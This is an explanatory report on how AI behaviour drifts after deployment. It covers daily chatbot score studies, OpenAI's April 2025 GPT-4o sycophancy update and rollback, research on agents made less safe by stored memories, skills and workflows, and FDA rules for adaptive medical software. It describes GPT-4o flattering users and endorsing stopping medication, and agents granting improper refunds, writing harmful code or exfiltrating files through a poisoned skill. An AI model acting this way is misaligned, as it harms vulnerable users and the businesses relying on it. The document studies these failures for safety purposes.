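Testing a model on only two dates can't show whether it changed gradually or all at once. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, collected answers from the ordinary chat websites every day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. He asked Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings to score 40 actions by recent US presidents from −5 (very harmful in the long run) to +5 (very beneficial). They also scored 15 imagined reforms.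 He ran each set of questions twice a day in fresh temporary chats so that stored memories couldn't affect the answers.

| Two scores for the same presidential action | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 (Mistral 0.55) |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 (Mistral about 1.0) |
| Chatbots from different companies or model lines, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |

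For every system except Mistral's chatbot, waiting 25 days therefore changed the score less than switching to a different model did. The two Opus settings are a special case because they use the same model and their scores differed by only 0.38 points.

Much of the change over 25 days had already appeared after one day. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, and for all the chatbots except Mistral's, the next 24 days added only another 0.06 to 0.14. But Vasilyev put the 40 actions in a new random order every day and used the same order for both of that day's runs. The same-day comparison therefore leaves out a source of noise that affects every comparison between days. He thinks the new order explains most of the one-day change, since one day of news could hardly change a judgment of something a president did years earlier. Shuffling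 the list again for each day's second run would have let him separate the effect of the order from the effect of the date.

News is a more plausible explanation for the slow growth after the first day, since the chatbots could search the web and the US midterm elections were weeks away. But a single abrupt change can also make the average grow slowly, because days further apart are more likely to fall on either side of it. Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its service on day 15. The move falls between the two days in only one of the 29 pairs of consecutive days, but in all five pairs of days that are 25 days apart.

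The abrupt change is obvious in the daily scores. Mistral's comments on the presidential actions became almost three times as long, its scores became milder, and its average confidence in them fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. The company had announced the new service in its release notes but didn't say which model it used. In the chat window, the change looked mainly like a renamed option.

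Claude Sonnet 5 changed for a few days and then changed back. Vasilyev asked it every day for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it rated the imagined reforms as less beneficial. A model's statement about its own cutoff isn't reliable, but here it changed together with the comment length and the ratings, so Anthropic may well have been running a different model or configuration under the same name.

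Claude Opus 5 became noticeably more neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September. The share of actions it scored as zero rose from 0.3% to 8.0% at one effort setting and from 2.5% to 14.3% at the other. The episode ended on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev chose the five days after seeing the data, which makes almost any difference look impressive, so he also compared all the days before the release with all the days after it. In that comparison, 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly, but the measures are closely related, so these aren't 11 separate confirmations. He doesn't know the cause. The episode probably also inflated the figure for Opus's drift over the month, because two of the five pairs of days that are 25 days apart include one of the five unusual days.

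These findings are consistent with Anthropic's promise about fixed names, which applies to its API. Vasilyev used the chat websites, where a company can also change the system prompt, the search tools or how requests are routed. Longer studies have found similar patterns. According to Vasilyev, Cen and colleagues questioned a dozen models nearly every day around the 2024 US election. Some answers changed gradually and others abruptly, and only some of the abrupt changes coincided with known updates.

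### Repeating a published result

The August benchmark result for "gpt-5-chat-latest" did not repeat two months later, which could have happened without anyone making a mistake. Anyone who ran the benchmark in October under the same model name would have reached the opposite conclusion about how the model treats vulnerable users.

A failure like this is easiest to catch when the model stops answering most questions. Some social scientists use language models to simulate answers to opinion surveys. A team using GPT-4 for the survey in the table would have noticed a problem at once, because the response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. A team using GPT-3.5 would have had no such warning, because the model answered almost every question on both dates, even though more than a quarter of its answers changed.

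Naming a dated version in the paper solves this problem only until the provider retires that version. Kirgis and colleagues graded the replies for the comparison between August and October with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. After that date, other researchers probably won't be able to repeat even the grading exactly, unless OpenAI gives them special access. They could use a different grader, but would first have to check that it gives similar scores to the same replies.

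Saved answers can still be studied after the model that produced them is gone. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and all the responses from both dates, which let Narayanan and Kapoor read what GPT-4 had written in March and notice that it had skipped the divisions. Vasilyev has also published his 16,500 scores and comments. Other researchers can use such records to check an analysis or try a new one, but they would need the old model itself to find out how it would have answered a new prompt, such as a differently worded request for steps put to GPT-4 in June 2023.

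## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so heavily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that the chatbot reassured people who told it that they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The same post describes how OpenAI trained and tested the update and why it released it, so outsiders can follow this learned change in unusual detail.

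### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The Friday entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes" to how the model responds. By Saturday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), chief executive Sam Altman had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery.

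OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users followed on Tuesday.

The developer Simon Willison (2025) published the system prompt from before and after Sunday's edit, which replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase hadn't caused the problem, and other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer. The edit was meant to contain behavior the model had learned in training. OpenAI could make the change quickly because it didn't alter the model's weights, but for the same reason the edit couldn't remove that behavior.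 Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, made much the same point at the time.

A user who kept asking the same question that week could therefore have received answers from at least three combinations of weights and system prompt, all called GPT-4o.

### The suspected cause

OpenAI updates a chat model by fine-tuning it on examples of good responses and then applying reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The model's final behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how heavily it weights each one.

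The April update combined several candidate improvements, including changes to the use of feedback and memory, and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

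Changes that look harmless can combine to make training favour flattery, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the original rewards put a candid reply 0.40 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 0.15 points towards flattery. The candid reply still leads by 0.25 after one change and by 0.10 after two. After all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.05, so training starts to favour it. Testing each change separately would find no reversal.

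The effects of real changes may not simply add up, since one change may strengthen the effect of another. For example, a model that remembers what a user enjoys hearing has more ways to please that user. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI tested the combination of changes it meant to release. That was the only one it had to test, although ten candidate changes can be combined in 1,023 ways, too many for any company to train and test a model for each. The choice of tests is therefore at least as important in explaining what happened as the mixture of changes.

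OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. Other accounts attribute more of the problem to user feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. None of these accounts shows whether the feedback would have been enough to cause the problem without the other changes.

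It isn't clear how new this use of the ratings was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used them this way before, but the post of 29 April describes them as a normal part of training. The new element may have been a separate reward signal, or the weight it received.

### What each check showed

| Check before release | What it covered | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good, but no release test tracked sycophancy |
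| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No specific results for this update |
| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | The small group of users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | How the model feels in conversation | Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off |

The offline results could all be accurate and still provide almost no information about flattery. A model can solve the same maths problems as its predecessor and still tell every user that their business plan is brilliant. The safety tests would probably have missed the flattery too, because they mostly covered users trying to misuse the model, and these users were asking ordinary questions.

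The A/B tests had a worse problem, because flattery could improve the result. Their measures included thumbs ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward came from, so a model trained to win approval should do well on them whether it is useful or just agreeable. OpenAI was also choosing among several candidates, and if flattery makes users prefer a model and return to it more often, picking the highest scorer tends to favor a more flattering one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had narrowed many versions down to a handful by their scores for intelligence and safety, and the clear winner with users was one known internally as HH. Four employees said that people preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

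Invented probabilities can illustrate how the evidence might have been weighed. Suppose one candidate model in ten is sycophantic, and sycophantic candidates win 90% of their A/B tests while the others win 60%. A win then raises the chance that a candidate is sycophantic from 10% to about 14%. If expert testers feel uneasy about 80% of sycophantic candidates and 20% of the others, whatever the A/B result, their unease about a winning candidate raises the chance from 14% to 40%. A vague remark from an expert can be stronger evidence than a clear preference among users, provided that such remarks are more common when something is wrong.

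OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It said that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test finding. If the employees are right, though, people at OpenAI knew about the problem before release, and a lack of tests is only part of the explanation.

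OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, agrees that the company should have had such a test. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), he also asks what one would have shown and whether the rollback had solved the problem.

### A misleading record and a useful backup

OpenAI said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. Apart from new features such as scheduled tasks, its release notes list five updates before April 2025, in August, September and November 2024 and in January and March 2025. None of these had led to a public reversal like that of the April update.

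Five successful updates are weak evidence that a sixth will succeed. Even if every update had the same independent chance of failure, a 45% chance would still produce five successes in a row about one time in twenty. OpenAI had also changed the rewards for the sixth update, which made the earlier successes even weaker evidence about it.

The record of earlier updates was also worse than it seemed. Altman said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, which would include the one from March. Without a release test for sycophancy, people could easily have taken the lack of a scandal as evidence that an update had not made the model flattering.

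OpenAI could undo the update quickly because it had kept the March version, known internally as GG. Without it, the company would have had to rely on the edited system prompt while it trained a replacement. A saved version also helps engineers find the cause of a problem. They can compare how both versions answer the same prompts, or repeat the training from the same starting point with one ingredient left out to see whether the flattery disappears. OpenAI's teams examined the ingredients of HH after the reversal, but the company has not described their comparisons.

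The rollback restored the March version, which also tended to flatter users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost the March gains in maths, science and coding. After the rollback, a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god, and it replied that there was no evidence that any human is a literal deity. The answer was sensible, but one reply cannot show how much had changed, especially as she did not report asking HH the same question.

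### Does quick detection show that the process worked?

OpenAI decided to withdraw HH two days after the rollout was complete. The company argues that its tests will not catch everything, and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems such as changes in tone. This argument has some merit, because hundreds of millions of people ask a wider range of questions than any test set contains, and a company that can reverse an update within a day limits the harm from its mistakes. In June 2025, OpenAI also withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release. Automated monitoring had detected more flagged content, so the company did not have to wait for a public outcry as it had with HH.

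HH's sycophancy was easy to notice because the flattery was absurd and critics complained loudly. People who are pleased by a chatbot's agreement have little reason to complain about it. The March version drew no similar outcry and became the default again, even though Altman had called it too sycophantic.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The count doesn't show what caused each crisis. But HH was in general use for only about four days, so it can't explain a pattern that the reporters say lasted through the spring and summer. OpenAI found the fault within days, which is good evidence that it can find faults that annoy people, but much weaker evidence that it can find faults they enjoy.

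### Announcements since April 2025

In its May post, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. It has largely kept the first promise. Its release notes from early 2026 include separate entries for small changes to tone, such as a March update that reduced teasing phrases like "You'll never believe". This is a clear improvement on August 2024, when the company announced an update with a joke about bug fixes and said it could not yet describe exactly how the responses differed.

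OpenAI's disclosure of model changes has had lapses. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on an answer at some settings, and accidentally reduced it at the "Extended" setting too. It disclosed this in its release notes on 4 February, 25 days later, when it reversed the accidental reduction. The 2026 entries about tone and response style also describe improvements without listing known limitations. OpenAI disclosed more about a later model in *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, which gives safety results for an incremental change, including mental health tests with simulated users.

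### Tests for flattery, inside and outside OpenAI

OpenAI also promised to make sycophancy tests part of its release process. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its *GPT-5 System Card* claimed significant advances in reducing sycophancy. According to results quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a fixed set of messages and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The essay welcomes the drop but warns that training against obvious flattery may eventually teach a model to flatter in ways that people don't notice.

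Outside tests support part of this claim. In the 20-turn simulated conversations that Kirgis and colleagues studied, GPT-5 behaved mostly badly in mid-August and mostly well in early October, perhaps because OpenAI updated it on 3 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that this update gave 65% to 80% fewer undesirable responses in sensitive conversations than the 15 August version. A fixed set of messages could easily miss behaviour that builds up over 20 turns, so OpenAI's August results need not conflict with those of Kirgis and colleagues.

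Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but said GPT-5 missed harmful patterns in longer conversations. They tested how well the models recognised distress, so their findings bear only indirectly on flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, looked for a subtler kind of flattery. Their chatbot discussed 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, with people who had already said which way they were leaning. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported that leaning. When they sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, the average model was about as sycophantic as theirs, and newer models were not clearly more or less so. This is a reason not to assume that the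 whole problem has gone away, although it does not contradict OpenAI's figures, since the average covers many companies and a model can stop gushing while still favoring arguments that support the user's leaning.

In the same experiment, participants found the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when Conlon and Schwardmann made it more sycophantic. This complicates the usual explanation of the April A/B tests, that users simply want flattery. HH may have won because of its other improvements, or because people like some flattery but not the amount in this experiment. Many users did miss GPT-4o's manner when GPT-5 replaced it, and OpenAI brought the old model back for paying customers. By October, Altman was promising a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore still had a commercial reason to make its models agreeable, even after it had begun testing for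 sycophancy.

A lower sycophancy score can also hide a new fault. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position when the user endorses it and when a source described as reliable does. Models that were less swayed by users also tended to be less swayed by the reliable source. A company that tested only for sycophancy could therefore see a better score and release a model that had become less responsive to reliable sources.

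## Agents with fixed weights and growing memory

Many agents store text from earlier tasks and add it to later inputs, so their behaviour can change from week to week while their weights stay the same. OpenAI undid its April update to GPT-4o by restoring the model's March weights, but restoring weights would not reverse changes caused by stored text.

### From a stored note to a different action

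Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, describe the usual cycle. After each task, the software has a record of the agent's actions and some feedback on the result. It condenses these into a short note and saves the note in a memory, *M*. When a new request *x* arrives, the software searches the memory for relevant notes, *M*(*x*), and adds them to the request. The output is

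*y* = π([*x*; *M*(*x*)], θ)

where π is the model, θ its weights, and the square brackets join the request and the notes into one text.

Some agents also store skills (written procedures for recurring jobs) and tools (working code). A skill, like a note, influences the model as text in the input. A tool runs as a program, so a mistake in it can affect later tasks even if the model never rereads the code.

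Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer complaints. On Monday a customer writes, "My headphones arrived two days late. What can you do?" The agent apologises and refunds the postage. On Tuesday another customer demands a full refund for a kettle bought six months earlier. The agent agrees, the customer leaves a five-star rating, and the software saves the note "Offering a refund early leads to top ratings." On Wednesday a third customer sends exactly the same message as the first. The software finds the note and adds it to the input, and the agent refunds the full price.

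The note has an effect only if the software retrieves it and the model acts on it. The agent might give a full refund 1% of the time without the note and 70% of the time with it. If the search finds the note for 80% of such messages, the refund rate rises from 1% to about 56% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 1%). The agent is non-stationary by the definition used for other systems.

### The objection that the input has changed

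The model worked the same way on both days, but its input was longer on Wednesday than on Monday. It might have given the same refund on Monday if someone had pasted in the note. On this view, the example shows only that different inputs can produce different outputs, as in any program.

*Layered Mutability* (2026), a study of agents whose instructions and memory can change, points out that an agent restored to its original instructions and an empty memory sends the provider exactly the same bytes as it did at the start. Because the model's weights are fixed, the agent's behaviour must return to what it was, apart from noise.

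Users and testers can see an agent with fixed weights give different outputs to the same input, because its stored text, like the web pages an assistant retrieves, is usually not part of what they compare. In one run in *Layered Mutability*, researchers undid an edit to an agent's description of itself but kept 50 memories from the period when the edit was in force. The agent's responses stayed almost as far from the originals as before the edit was undone. The memories are a plausible cause, although the run doesn't prove it. Anyone who checked only the visible description would have thought the agent was back to normal.

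Testers often remove memory on purpose, as Vasilyev did by using temporary chats, so their results describe an assistant without the stored notes that a regular user's assistant may have. Testing with a copy of the memory solves only part of the problem, because the agent's own actions help determine what the memory will contain later. For example, a tester can know exactly how the model responds to the refund note but not whether the agent will ever write such a note.

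Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI at IBM, told the company's magazine, IBM Think, that modern AI relies on static weights to build trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." He was talking about models that keep learning, but the shop's agent breaks the same expectation even though its weights are static.

### Agents that change through experience

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that change themselves through their own work. It calls these changes misevolution when they have unintended, harmful results. In separate experiments, it examines changes to the agents' weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which the software calls the model and combines its answers).

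In the main memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software repair tasks three times and saved strategies from them. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code, with and without the strategies in its input. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, it apparently neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9%.

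The shop example above is based on another of their experiments, in which a customer service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds. Shao and colleagues gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This could explain the change, although ten questions give only a rough measure of safety. By contrast, when models retrained their own weights on data they had generated, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps.

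For a larger test, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. They made 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which past success had coincided with a questionable shortcut. Seven models took no unsafe actions without the memories, but acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average with them. The test shows how strongly a biased memory can affect an agent, but not how often agents acquire one in ordinary use.

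Changing the workflow also had a large effect. Software for optimizing an agent's performance on programming problems produced a workflow that generates three answers independently and combines them. With this workflow, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful. For tools, Shao and colleagues measured how often agents acted unsafely, but not whether that rate had changed. Agents made a tool for a harmless task, then were given a similar task with a security risk. On average, they handled 65.5% of the risky tasks unsafely. In about half of the unsafe cases, the tool itself was vulnerable. In the rest, the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

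Zhao and colleagues took their agents' memories only from harmless tasks. They tested seven models before and after adding these memories, using separate sets of harmful instructions for web and household tasks. The table gives the share of harmful instructions the agents carried out.

| Model | Browser test | Second web test | Simulated household |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% to 50.0% | 56.9% to 63.6% | 21.2% to 29.0% |
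| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% to 23.0% | 34.6% to 37.7% | 30.1% to 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% to 61.0% | 39.7% to 42.5% | 24.5% to 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% to 53.0% | 45.9% to 51.1% | 25.3% to 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% to 76.0% | 51.8% to 54.2% | 20.1% to 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% to 73.0% | 56.2% to 58.1% | 20.4% to 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% to 77.0% | 56.6% to 58.4% | 15.6% to 21.2% |

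Some of the smaller rises could be chance, but all 21 comparisons showed a rise. Longer inputs can also change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control that replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. On the browser test, the extra instructions raised the rate by 0 to 3 points in five models, while memories built up during use raised it by 5 to 16.

They think the memories had this effect because notes from successful tasks describe how to get things done but rarely when to stop. Retrieving more notes at once made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless. Part of the increase is less worrying, because in 18% to 39% of the household cases that changed from safe to unsafe, the memory had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. These agents had previously been safe partly because they were incompetent. Adding notes about refusals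 reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied stored skills in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. They deleted everything else between tasks, including files and chat history, so any lasting change had to come through the skill library. Each agent worked through alternating groups of malicious and harmless tasks, then did three harmless tasks in a new session. For example, a user might have an agent save a project set-up procedure that also sends private files to an outside address. The agent could then send out private files when someone later asks only for the standard set-up.

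The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent software and skill-writing method, all using the same model. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. One method caused harm in 25% to 31% of the final tasks on all four agents, and another caused none. Even with the same weights, the way the software writes and retrieves skills can determine whether harm from an earlier session recurs in a later one.

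When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that harmless memories make agents less safe, because Mao and colleagues used harmless final tasks, while Zhao and colleagues asked their agents to do harmful things. Memories of ordinary work may rarely lead to harm on ordinary requests but still make an agent more likely to comply with a dangerous one.

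### User profiles and agreement

Chat assistants can also keep a profile of each user, which may make them more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chats from 38 students and condensed each student's chats into a memory profile. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

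Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic responses 30% of the time without stored context, and adding a profile raised the rate by about 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. The full chats had much less effect than the profiles on Gemini (12 points) and Claude (2 points). But the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for much of the difference.

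Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used better controls and a stricter definition, counting only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before that user's message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. Another user's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding reduced it slightly. The effect therefore seems to depend on the profile's content rather than its length.

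The rate rose for every model, but by only 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Placing the long technical conversation between the profile and the message reduced the profile's effect to about 4 points. The profiles were synthetic and the messages were designed to elicit agreement, so the figures don't measure how often real assistants agree when they shouldn't. They suggest, however, that an assistant could become more agreeable as it stores more information about a user, even if its provider never updates the model.

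### Memory stored in weights: Nested Learning and Hope

The memory described so far is text stored outside the model. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, makes the boundary between memory and model less clear. It describes a standard language model as having parts that update at two extreme rates. Attention, which relates the words of the current input to one another, adjusts with every new token, while the layers that hold most of the model's long-term knowledge never change after training.

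Their prototype, Hope, adds parts that update at rates in between. The fast parts adapt quickly but soon lose what they have stored, while the slow parts keep information longer. When a fast part loses information, Hope can sometimes recover some of it from a slower part. Hope also includes a component that learns how to modify itself.

Suppose a shop ran a model like this, with one part updating every hundred tokens and another every million. The refund incident could affect the fast part within the same conversation, but the slow part only much later, along with the rest of that million tokens. The shop could not then remove the lesson by deleting a note, because the lesson would be stored in the updated parts of the model.

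According to IBM Think, Google reported that Hope was better than a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, at predicting text and answering common-sense questions. It also beat some rival designs at finding a small piece of information in a long text. These results support updating different parts of a model at different speeds, but Goodhart told the magazine that they do not solve forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues also tested how well models learn new languages and new categories, but they list no test of whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests. Goodhart added that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users.

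### Reading a memory and testing its effect

Text memory is much easier to inspect than a learned change to weights, such as one of Monolith's updates. An employee of the invented shop could read the refund note, guess its effect and delete it. Text is also easy to copy, so a tester can save the memory every day and later repeat an old request with the notes the agent had at the time.

Checking memories as the agent writes them can reduce harm. Mao and colleagues added software that looks for unsafe steps in each new skill, deletes or narrows them, and makes risky skills less likely to be retrieved. With two of the skill-writing methods, this cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also cut the share of harmless tasks completed there from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a version that took more care to keep useful steps, harm was slightly higher (5.3%), but the agent completed 52.0% of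 the harmless tasks.

A reviewer still can't tell how a memory will affect a given answer just by reading it. The notes in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues were harmless, so a reviewer looking for dangerous instructions would probably have approved them. The reviewer could make the opposite mistake with the skills that Mao and colleagues collected, some of which looked very dangerous but were never retrieved in the new session.

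Even correct, relevant notes don't guarantee a correct answer. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 306 questions for which the software always retrieved the right evidence, and the model still got 36 wrong. Two language-model judges attributed 16 of these errors to losing track of something that had changed, though human reviewers tended to give that explanation less often.

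The notes can also change without any new event. Some software repeatedly rewrites and merges old memories to keep them short. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that repeated rewriting increasingly changed the recorded times of events, or presented planned or uncertain events as having happened. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one, while leaving the rest of the input unchanged, raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points in three models. A user who once said they might move to Leeds could later get advice for someone who lives there.

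A tester can measure a memory's effect directly by repeating the same request with and without it, often enough to separate the effect from noise. *MemEvoBench* (2026) did this for a whole store of misleading memories, and unsafe answers were much less common without the store. Testing every combination of notes is rarely practical. If an agent has 200 notes and retrieves three at a time, there are about 1.3 million combinations. A log of which notes the software retrieved for each request would let a tester start with the combinations that have come up in use.

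## Medical software that may learn after approval

A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States generally has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first, using evidence about one version of the software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A company that wants to change its device usually has to apply again.

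The vendor IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list on 5 September 2026. About 96% had come through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

### The update problem

Suppose the FDA authorises a program that looks for strokes on brain scans, after a test on 500 scans in January. If the program then learns from every scan it reads, by June hospitals will rely on weights that nobody has tested. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, call this the "update problem". The regulator can either limit authorisation to the version it has examined or let the company sell software that keeps learning. Drugs rarely raise this question because a drug doesn't change with use.

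The FDA calls an algorithm locked if it always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) quotes this definition and reports that every AI device the agency had reviewed by then was locked. Taken literally, the definition would exclude a language model that samples its answers at random, even if its weights never changed.

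There is a good case for locking. Hospitals use the version that the regulator examined, and if it misses a stroke, investigators know which version to look at. Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company Ada Health, argue in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* for rules that would let devices change faster. Even they accept that locking makes it simple to trace changes and oversee safety.

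*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) points out that studies of a device after release typically take months or years to collect enough patients. A device that learned every day would have replaced the version under study long before the results came in. For some products the delay is unavoidable. The paper mentions a blood test for cancer whose developers checked its predictions against diagnoses made within 30 months. A regulator that has to approve each change can also refuse those made for commercial reasons. The paper notes that companies have sometimes altered medical products for such reasons, for example to extend a patent or to make it hard for competitors to compare their own products.

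Locking may lead companies to leave a mediocre device unimproved. Gerke and colleagues think makers avoid updates partly because of the expense, and partly because applying for an improvement signals that the existing product has a weakness.

### Locked models lose accuracy too

In the manuscript of their 2019 article, Babic and colleagues argue that focusing on the choice between locked and adaptive software misses the central risks. They name concept drift, covariate shift (a change in the mix of inputs, as when a hospital begins to treat older patients) and model instability. For instance, a new treatment may save patients whose symptoms used to mean they would probably die, but a locked model would keep predicting their deaths.

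Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, estimated how much a model's predictions would worsen if it were trained once and then kept fixed. The data came from more than 40,000 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2009 and 2019. The model used measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure to predict which patients would die in hospital. No hospital used it on patients; Feng reconstructed its performance from the records. Its average loss, a score for wrong or unsure predictions, rose from 0.08 at the start to 0.10 ten years later. These figures don't give the share of deaths the model missed. The model's true decline in performance may have been steeper, because the database shifts dates at random to protect patients' privacy, which blurs trends.

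Cases from real use tend to lack such figures. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* recounts that one of the clinic's algorithms broke when a vendor's minor software release changed the format of the results. The clinic also tried a vendor's stroke detector on ten patients known to have had strokes, and it identified one of them. Mayo traced the failure to the way its physicists had adjusted the radiation used in scans. In this case the settings differed between sites, but a hospital that changed its own scanner settings could presumably cause the same failure suddenly.

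An update can also change how people respond to a device. Gerke and colleagues describe an example from an FDA discussion paper, in which a company retrains an alarm for patients who are about to become unstable. The new version is as accurate as the old one and sounds 15 minutes earlier. Doctors may start to ignore the alarm if they rush to a patient and find nothing wrong yet.

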